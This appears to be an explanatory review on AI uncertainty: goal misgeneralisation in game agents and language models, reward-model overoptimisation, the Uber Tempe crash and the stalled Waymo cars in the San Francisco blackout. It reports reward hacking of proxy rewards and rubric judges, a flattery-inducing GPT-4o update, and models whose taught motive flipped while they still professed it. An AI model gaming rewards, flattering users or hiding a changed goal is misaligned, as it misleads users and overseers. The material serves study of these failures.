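These measures capture the agent's uncertainty about which button to press. An agent that has learned to go right has little of this uncertainty, even when it is next to a misplaced coin. It would show uncertainty about whether to go right at all only if it represented the alternative. The agent did not represent its uncertainty, as in the first kind of failure described at the start of the report.

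Trinh and colleagues then looked for the missing information by training two helpers directly on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. The helper that received the screen as input called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the first agent's internal representation of the screen. It called the expert 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, apparently because it had learned to call the expert near ledges, where coins often lay.

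They conclude that the first agent's network does not represent the coin at all, which may be slightly too strong. Langosco and colleagues mapped which parts of the screen affected their agent's estimate of future reward, and the coin occasionally showed up on these maps. Across 950 images, however, the coin's presence made no discernible difference to the estimate.

An agent may continue a mistaken behaviour even when it has clear evidence of the mistake. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, usually accompanied in training by a partner that took the correct route. When they substituted a partner that took a wrong route, the agent followed it and repeatedly lost points, doing far worse than it would have moving at random. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to stop. But following the partner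 had always worked in training, and the agent had never had to learn when to stop.

### More varied training

The simplest remedy is to train on situations where the intended goal and the learned goal require different actions. In Shah and colleagues' version of CoinRun, spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough to teach the agent to find coins anywhere. Other games need more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent with cheese in the top right corner, then widened the area where the cheese could appear. The agent kept relying on location until that area was quite large.

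The 2% figure does not hold for every game. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of levels that distinguished the intended goal from the proxy goal an agent might learn instead. In two of their three maze games, ordinary training failed until that share reached about 10%. In the third, about 1% was enough.

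A larger difficulty is knowing what to vary, because anyone who thinks of moving the coin has already noticed the ambiguity. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic for a user who always met her friends in restaurants. The goals "book restaurants" and "book what she prefers" would fit its training equally well, and few designers would have thought to include a pandemic in that training.

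### Searching for the levels that matter

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to make the training process find such situations by itself, using regret, which is the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score:

regret(agent, level) = best possible score − agent's score

Ordinary training maximises the average score. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the coin is away from the end in 1% of levels. An agent that always runs to the end then averages at most 0.01 below the best possible score. Training rarely finds a perfect solution, and if it can stop anywhere within 0.01 of the best average, it can produce this agent.

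Minimax-regret training instead minimises the agent's regret on the worst possible mix of levels. A second part of the training program, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent's regret is high and trains the agent on them. An agent that ignores the coin has a regret of up to 1 on levels where the coin has moved, so the adversary keeps supplying such levels until the agent goes for the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent sees the whole level and training gets its worst-case regret within 0.01 of the minimum, it has a regret of at most 0.01 on any mix of levels.

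Real algorithms only approximate this adversary. In a maze where the cheese was usually in one corner, every regret-based method tested learned the right goal when 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere, while ordinary training needed 10%. The strongest method was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of atypical levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

That version had an unrealistic advantage because a separate program calculated the best possible score for each level. Without that program, the method has to use the highest score the agent has achieved on that level. This worked badly in Keys and Chests, where the agent collects keys but earns points only by opening chests. In levels with few chests, the agent rarely got a high score by luck, so the method underestimated its regret. Training with the most flexible adversary then produced worse results than ordinary training.

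The method also needs access to levels that show whether the agent has learned the wrong goal. If the level generator never moves the coin and the adversary cannot move it, the method will not find any. The reward must also be correct in those rare levels, where designers are most likely to have overlooked something.

### Keeping both readings open

Another approach is to keep every goal that fits the training data and be careful where they disagree. Inverse reward design, discussed later, applies a similar idea to the reward that designers write down. Armstrong and colleagues tried keeping multiple goals on CoinRun. Their agent collected images from 50 levels where the coin had been moved, but received no rewards there. An algorithm compared these images with the training data and produced two candidate goals, corresponding to reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. One version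 of the agent pursued the average of the two goals. The other pursued the correct goal, which a person chose after looking at one image illustrating each.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that always moves right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.1% |
| Agent pursuing the average of both goals | 65.4% |
| Agent told which goal is correct | 71.7% |

One answer from a person improved on the cautious compromise by about 6 percentage points. This agent could present the ambiguity itself to the person, whereas Trinh and colleagues' agent could ask only which move to make.

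The result deserves some caution because Armstrong and colleagues were testing their own company's proprietary algorithm, on one game. The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and it is hard to say how many coins it could have reached, because there was no comparison agent rewarded for reaching moved coins in training. The algorithm also needed pictures of the new situation in advance. Shah and colleagues point out more generally that a system may hardly ever act if it must defer to people whenever any of its candidate goals conflict. If it averages the goals instead, its behaviour depends heavily on how much weight each one gets at the start.

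### The same ambiguity in language models

Shah and colleagues found a mild case in Gopher, a language model from DeepMind. They showed it ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknowns, in which the computer asked for both values before answering. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher replied "What's 6?" The examples were consistent with both asking only for missing values and always asking a question first. Gopher's behaviour matched the second, even though the prompt also described the task in words.

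Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Their models had to choose which of five ships to send on a trading run. Some first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Each then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. The researchers tested GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese open model, on cases where the two conflicted. The documents, rather than the learner's built-in preferences, determined which goal it had learned: the version that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the version that had read about profit chose profit 92% of the time.

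The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13%, and profit-seeking in the other model fell from 92% to 46%. As in CoinRun, a few unambiguous cases outweighed many ambiguous ones. That helped in CoinRun, but here it means a few badly chosen examples can undo a motive the developers deliberately taught.

The charter model trained with the 2% of contrary examples still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so conversation did not reveal the change. The training method also mattered. In a test on another model, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after training on worked examples, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. In a variant with written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter but then chose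 profit.

Related studies find unintended generalisation even when the training examples look harmless. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that training on narrow, factually defensible material shifted models' views on many topics it didn't cover. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) found that training on documents can link two behaviours, so that later training on one also brings out the other. It also cites Betley and colleagues, who found that training on outdated bird names led models to behave more generally as if they were in the 19th century, and that training on insecure code made them misaligned on unrelated questions.

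*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups the insecure-code effect with goal misgeneralisation. The comparison only partly fits, because insecure code is itself a bad example, while every reward in CoinRun was correct. The bird-name experiment is closer to goal misgeneralisation, since the old names fit both a narrow habit and a broader persona. All these experiments show that language models can generalise in unintended ways from ambiguous data. They provide little evidence of how often this happens in commercial models, whose training Baines and colleagues say they could only approximate from public information.

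### Whether "goal" is the right word

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* states that the CoinRun agent learned the goal "go to the end of the level", but Langosco and colleagues note that other goals might explain the same behaviour, such as heading for a tall wall. To test whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right, they made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which favours "move right". Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. That part and the part that chooses actions had learned different things, so it is unclear which of them reflects the agent's goal.

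They also propose a formal test of whether a system's movements are more probable if it is pursuing some reward or if it is following a simple rule about its immediate surroundings. The test gave sensible answers for artificial paths on a small grid, but the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex games.

Shah and colleagues use a less demanding definition, under which a system has a goal in a given setting if its behaviour there amounts to performing some task well, even if it doesn't represent the goal internally or desire anything. They can therefore apply the term even to an image classifier that learned to detect snow instead of wolves. In that case, talking about a "goal" adds little to saying that the classifier relied on the wrong feature.

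*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses a stronger notion of goals, in which the system represents them internally. This distinction helps predict what happens as systems improve. If an agent plans using a mistaken idea of what is valuable, better planning will make it more effective at pursuing the wrong thing. That risk is smaller if the agent merely has a habit of moving right.

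CoinRun is weak evidence for the stronger notion, because a script that only moves right closely matched the trained agent. The maze agent trained with cheese in the top right corner is better evidence. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still found its way to the corner through mazes it had never seen, which would be difficult if it had only learned to move in one direction.

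## Reward models trained on limited human judgements

The designers of CoinRun could program the correct reward because a computer can check whether a character has touched a coin. No program can check in the same way whether a summary is good or advice is helpful, so developers estimate the reward from human judgements and train on the estimate. The estimate is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. With too much training, the proxy score keeps rising while the actual quality gets worse, which researchers call overoptimisation. Several teams had noticed this before *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it carefully.

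### From comparisons to scores

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes the usual procedure. People see two summaries of the same post and choose the better one. A reward model, which is a language model altered to output a single number, learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trains another language model to write summaries that the reward model scores highly.

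The Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores r(A) and r(B) of two answers into a predicted choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the predicted split is even. If A's score is 1 point higher, 73% of people are predicted to choose A, and if it is 2 points higher, 88% are. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

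A few comparisons give only a rough estimate of how far answer A's reward score should lead answer B's. Suppose 75% of people prefer A, which corresponds to a lead of 1.1. With 400 comparisons, the estimate would usually fall between 0.9 and 1.3. With four comparisons, all four people would choose A almost a third of the time, and the best-fitting lead would then be infinite. Reward models avoid infinite leads by generalising from similar answers, but it is uncertain whether those generalisations are correct. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model whose training comparisons always favoured longer answers. It may give longer answers higher scores even at lengths nobody has judged.

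Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, showed that reward models trained on the same human judgements can prefer different answers. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that fix a model's starting values and the order or selection of its data. On answers like those in the training data, the models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 new answers, they picked different ones more than half the time.

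### Why the highest score disappoints

Suppose a language model writes 100 equally good answers, each with a true value of 0, and the reward model scores them with random errors drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The scores average about 0, but the highest averages about 2.5. That answer's true value is still 0, so picking it just selects the largest error. With 10,000 answers, the highest score would average nearly 3.9, with no improvement in quality.

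*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in decision analysis, where analysts rank options by estimated value. It proved that even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than estimated.

Usually some answers really are better than others. If true values and errors both follow normal distributions with a mean of 0, then on average

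true value = score × Var(true values) / (Var(true values) + Var(errors))

If both variances are 1, the highest-scoring of 100 answers has an average score of about 3.5 and an average true value of about 1.8. It is half as good as its score indicates, but still much better than a random answer.

The formula also shows how to correct each score, by shrinking it more the noisier it is. Suppose true values have a variance of 1. An answer with a score of 3 and an error variance of 4 has an expected value of 0.6, while one with a score of 2 and an error variance of 0.25 has an expected value of 1.6, so the answer with the lower score is the better choice. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used such a Bayesian analysis. The correction requires knowing how large the error is for each answer, and if the error is equally large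 for all of them, shrinking the scores doesn't change their order.

Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of noise cannot explain overoptimisation, because under the formula a higher score always means a higher true value on average. Quality can fall only if the errors behave differently among high-scoring answers.

### The gold-model experiment

Measuring a whole curve of true quality would have required a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one this "gold" model scored higher as the better answer. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

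They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n selection generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases they measured how far the result had moved from the starting model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

Here P(x) is the probability of answer x after optimisation, Q(x) is its probability under the starting model, and log is the natural logarithm. For best-of-n, they used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 3.6 for n = 100. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fitted the average gold score R:

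- **Best-of-n:** R(d) = d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The starting model has a score of 0. The coefficient α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly the gains shrink with distance. Both depend on the optimisation method and the proxy. For example, with the invented values α = 0.6 and β = 0.12, the best-of-n score peaks at 0.75 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers, and falls back to 0 when d reaches 5. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

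Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000. They then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it predicted the gold scores well while the proxy scores kept rising.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the selected answers included:

| Answers generated | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
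|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy selected the right answer at n = 10 but a different one at higher n. The last two rows show that results for single questions do not follow the smooth average curve. The gold model rated the pothole slightly above the sponge, so it too is an imperfect judge of riddles. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want.

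Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score held up better under optimisation. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, where its scores no longer match their quality. The size of the language model being optimised mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

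Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference, whereas training on 8,000 different ones produced much better results. The uncertainty was epistemic because the proxies lacked information about the gold model's preferences, and only new judgements reduced it.

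### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the gain in true quality over the starting model cannot exceed

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound has two parts because either quantity can be the bottleneck. A model that stays close to its starting point cannot concentrate on the very best answers, and M comparisons cover at most 2M answers from which to identify them.

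Because of the logarithm, the bound rises slowly as data is added. If p is 1 and K is not the bottleneck, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 1,000,000 raises the bound by only about 38%. The formula also suggests setting K near log(pM), since moving further from the starting model risks overoptimisation without raising the bound.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A curve proportional to √(log M), plus a constant, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gold score, or about 95% to 96% when they added noise to the labels. Curves based on M or √M fitted far worse. But for the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as √(log M), so the evidence for diminishing returns is stronger than for this exact formula. The theory also assumes that comparisons give no information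 about answers that weren't compared, whereas real reward models generalise. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human judges.

### Asking several reward models

If one reward model overrates a strange answer, others may disagree with it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. Such a group is called an ensemble. They compared three ways of combining the scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest score (worst-case scoring), and subtracting a penalty for disagreement:

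combined score = mean − λ × variance

λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose four models score a strange answer 2 and the fifth scores it −3, while all five score an ordinary answer 0.8. The strange answer has the higher mean score, 1. But its lowest score is −3, and its penalised score with λ = 0.5 is −1, so both pessimistic methods choose the ordinary answer.

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with 25% of the labels reversed, because human annotators typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles achieved final gold scores about 30% higher than single reward models with clean labels, and about 75% higher with noisy ones. Averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy, but the pessimistic methods did not. In reinforcement learning, pessimism reduced overoptimisation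 but did not eliminate it.

Eisenstein and colleagues obtained less encouraging results with real human judgements. They compared single reward models, ensembles whose members shared pretraining, and ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. In a summarisation task, they used each to choose the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model compared the choices with summaries from the starting model. The choices of separately pretrained ensembles won 90% of these comparisons, against 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models.

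But the ensemble members also shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to roughly 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length when the training rewarded quality. When it rewarded factual accuracy instead, they became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. All the ensemble members rewarded these changes, so combining their scores did not prevent them.

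Disagreement between reward models reveals only the errors that differ from one model to another. If all the models learn from the same human comparisons, they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Worst-case scoring, which gives each answer the lowest score from any of the models, helps only if at least one model does not overrate the answer.

Coste and colleagues may also have missed errors that their proxies shared with their gold model. The gold model was a reward model trained on human preferences, so if it overrated long answers, proxies that did the same would have appeared accurate. Eisenstein and colleagues found a similar problem with their own evaluator, a larger reward model. It detected less overoptimisation than a separate language model that had not learned from the same preference data.

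### Staying close to the starting model

Developers commonly add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximises

average proxy score − w × KL

where w is the weight of the penalty. The reward model is most reliable on answers like those it was trained on, and the penalty discourages the language model from straying far from them.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved, but did not produce a better model at any given distance. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. With a single reward model, Coste and colleagues needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, which noticeably reduced performance. With a pessimistic ensemble, a weight of 0.01 was enough and did not notably reduce performance. Pessimistic scoring discourages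 suspicious answers individually, so the penalty does not have to limit every change.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a distance penalty can fail completely if extreme errors are too common. They write the proxy score as the true value plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise.

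Suppose the starting model produces answers with an error above t with probability 1/t², which is a heavy tail. A new model behaves identically except that it produces such answers with probability 10/t. This adds at least 10 to the average proxy score, yet the KL divergence becomes tiny as t grows. With a light tail, where the original probability is e^−t, the same trick always costs about 10:

| Error threshold t | New probability | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
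|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case, a model can therefore get an enormous proxy score while being almost identical to the starting model and no more useful. The theorem proves that such models exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues add that a bounded reward would rule them out.

If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, gradually relaxing the KL penalty provably raises true value without limit. In tests of two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts, the scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. The study also included a search for texts that would receive extreme scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

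However, light-tailed errors alone do not make optimisation safe. Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell without any sign of extreme errors, probably because real errors depend on the answer. A reward model that overrates length makes its largest errors on the longest answers, and optimisation produces more of those answers. Kwa and colleagues accept that real reward models seem to violate their independence assumption.

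### Getting new judgements, or discounting doubtful ones

Developers can also stop periodically, ask people to compare the model's latest answers, and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their reinforcement-learning curve. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the total gold score rises by

β × d × log k

For example, four rounds add about 1.4 when β = 0.1 and d = 10. The gain comes from having judgements about the kinds of answers the model now produces. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and expect the formula to fail when the rounds are very short.

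Recent work tries to make better use of existing judgements by estimating how reliable each score is. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) notes that reward models usually output a single number with no indication of when it is unreliable. It adds calibrated uncertainty estimates and uses them to adjust how much each score influences training. It reports better calibration and less exploitation of reward errors on three preference datasets. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces rewards in proportion to uncertainty from both the model's unfamiliarity with a situation and disagreement among human annotators.

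A reward model's score can be uncertain because the answer is unfamiliar or because people disagree about it, and these cases arguably call for different responses. Unfamiliarity is a reason to distrust the score and collect more comparisons. If many people have judged an answer and remain divided, the score may be accurate, and discounting it could push the model being trained towards bland answers that nobody objects to.

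*RewardUQ* (2026) provides a common framework for testing methods that estimate a reward model's uncertainty, including how the model's design and training affect those estimates. Ensembles failed the hardest test, in which every model confidently makes the same mistake. A method that is well calibrated on ordinary preference data may still fail this test, because optimisation moves the answers away from that data.

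### Graders in current training

Many developers now train models on open-ended tasks using rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. A language model acts as judge and scores each answer against the list. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. The biases include a preference for long answers and for answers that contain claims about how good they are. Averaging several of the judge's scores for the same answer would reduce the noise but not the bias.

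The rubric may also be incomplete. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples in which a language model wrote a rubric without an essential criterion, such as a factual check, and a poor answer received full marks. Even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would give that answer full marks.

Like the gold-model experiment, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades answers with both the training judge and a stronger judge. Models trained on medical and scientific rubrics learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers. The paper proposes ignoring a random selection of the criteria at each training step, which worked best when 30% to 50% were removed. This raised the stronger judge's scores by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. These gains are modest, and the method cannot add criteria that are missing from the rubric.

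OpenAI's GPT-4o showed a related failure after an update released on 25 April 2025 made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later, as it explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The ratings were plentiful, but a thumbs-up shows only that a user liked an answer, which is weak evidence that the answer was good for them.

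Starting with GPT-5.1, ChatGPT developed a habit of mentioning goblins. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that a reward used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest. The habit then spread to other modes through later training, and OpenAI removed the reward and the personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the habit had not shown up as a fall in test scores or a spike in training measurements. One goblin in one answer is harmless, so someone comparing two answers would have little reason to object to it. As with the lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found, the problem is visible only across many answers, and people who judge one pair at a time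 don't see the overall pattern.

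## Driverless cars in Tempe and San Francisco

A driverless car's sensor readings often leave it unclear what an object is or where it is going. Engineers call this perception uncertainty, and they have to decide whether the car should then carry on, slow down, stop or request human help. On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car carried on and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. On 20 December 2025, during a power cut in San Francisco, driverless taxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, stopped and requested help. So many did this at once that they blocked the streets.

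### The last six seconds in Tempe

The Uber car was a Volvo XC90 with an experimental driving system and a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Shortly before 10 pm, the car was doing about 44 mph in the right-hand lane. Herzberg was walking across the road from the left, at a place with no pedestrian crossing.

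The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". The label determined the object's likely goal, which for a vehicle in a traffic lane was normally to continue along that lane. The system combined this goal with the object's earlier positions (its tracking history) to predict the object's path, and it took avoiding action only if that path crossed the car's own.

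| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
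| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

At 1.5 seconds the system planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the system registered an emergency for the first time.

### How the labels hid her path

Whenever the label changed, the system treated Herzberg as a new object and ignored her tracking history. Without earlier positions it could not tell that she was moving, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the system assigned her the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the next lane, but she was walking across the lanes. No prediction put her even partly in the car's way until 1.5 seconds before impact.

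The correct label might not have been enough, because the system was not designed to allow for jaywalking and assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing. It could still have projected her path from her speed and direction if it had consistently labelled her as a pedestrian, but it never did.

The label switched several times in about a second, so the classification was clearly uncertain. The system should have planned for a wider range of places where she might go next, but it planned as if its current label were certain. To use invented numbers, the readings might make a vehicle 50% likely, a bicycle riding along the lane 30% likely and a person crossing the road 20% likely. A system that used all three possibilities would calculate a 20% risk that someone will walk in front of the car, which is ample reason to slow down. A system that used only the most likely label would predict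 that a vehicle will stay in the next lane, and would ignore the risk of a person crossing.

The system also relied on the label more than it needed to. Even without a label, a few successive positions would have shown that something was moving across the road. The uncertainty was epistemic, and the sensors had already collected the information needed to reduce it.

### A second's delay before braking

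Uber's system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber called this delay "action suppression" and had added it because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the system did not alert her.

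After the delay, the system braked hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have softened the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The fear of false alarms was reasonable. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* counts 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind. The NTSB does not attribute these to false alarms, but needless hard braking would make such collisions more likely. The NTSB accepted that a momentary delay may be reasonable in an experimental system. It objected to combining the delay with a design that did not brake when braking could only reduce the force of a crash.

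The delay probably mattered less than the failure to brake in the seconds before it. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact and could have stopped in time by braking at roughly 3 m/s², less than half the system's limit of 7 m/s². At 1.2 seconds, immediate braking could no longer have prevented the collision, because the car was only about 22 metres away and needed at least 27 metres to stop from 43 mph at that limit. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking then would have lowered the impact speed to the low or mid 30s mph, or to the low 20s with the looser limit on how fast braking could build up that Uber adopted after the crash.

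### The operator as the last safeguard

Uber relied mainly on the operator to handle emergencies. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact, looked up about 1 second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash.

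It also listed contributing causes at Uber: poor risk assessment, poor supervision, and a failure to counter automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. In autumn 2017 Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the cameras that filmed them. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking in autonomous mode, because Volvo's radar and Uber's might interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for choosing between the two systems' commands. Volvo's simulations suggest that its system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

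Uber's software did not allow for jaywalkers, although they were foreseeable. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators said they routinely met jaywalkers, and their training used motorised dummies to simulate them.

After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's history when its label changed, and to include crossing the road outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. It also removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe. When Uber ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash, the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking with more than 4 seconds left. Uber ran this test itself, on a case it had already studied closely, and the software included other changes. The company reported no increase in false alarms without the delay,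 but it had by then lowered its maximum testing speed from 45 mph to 25 mph.

### San Francisco's dark signals

The software in Tempe was built to keep going unless it was sure of a danger. Waymo's cars stop more readily, and they contact a remote team when they are unsure how to proceed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the remote worker advises the car on the safest action but does not drive it, and the car then typically proceeds.

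The San Francisco outage followed a fire at an electricity substation. According to Smart Cities Dive (2025), the outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no power. Traffic signals went dark across much of the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. At a four-way stop, every driver stops and they take turns to cross. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go.

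Three days later, Waymo reported in a post titled *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that the outage had caused a sharp rise in requests for confirmation. The requests formed a backlog, and some cars waited so long for replies that they added to the congestion. Waymo said it had introduced the checks out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked well in smaller outages.

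At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, testified that the cars coped with the early part of the blackout but sent more and more requests for help as it continued into the evening. The Voice of San Francisco reports that just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area and that there were 1,593 stoppages, or about two per car. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that each stoppage lasted at least two minutes and that people had to move more than 60 cars by hand. These figures do not show how often the cars requested help, because a car could stop for several minutes and then cross successfully, and some may have stopped because of traffic.

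City staff also had trouble reaching Waymo. They called its first-responder hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. At 5:46 pm the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire (Mass Transit, *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*, 2026). Waymo paused its service at 6 pm.

### Why asking works for one car and fails for 800

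For a single car, asking is an excellent policy. It costs a minute or so and may prevent a crash. Whether it works for a fleet depends on how many requests arrive at once:

requests per hour = cars × dark signals per car per hour × share of signals at which a car asks

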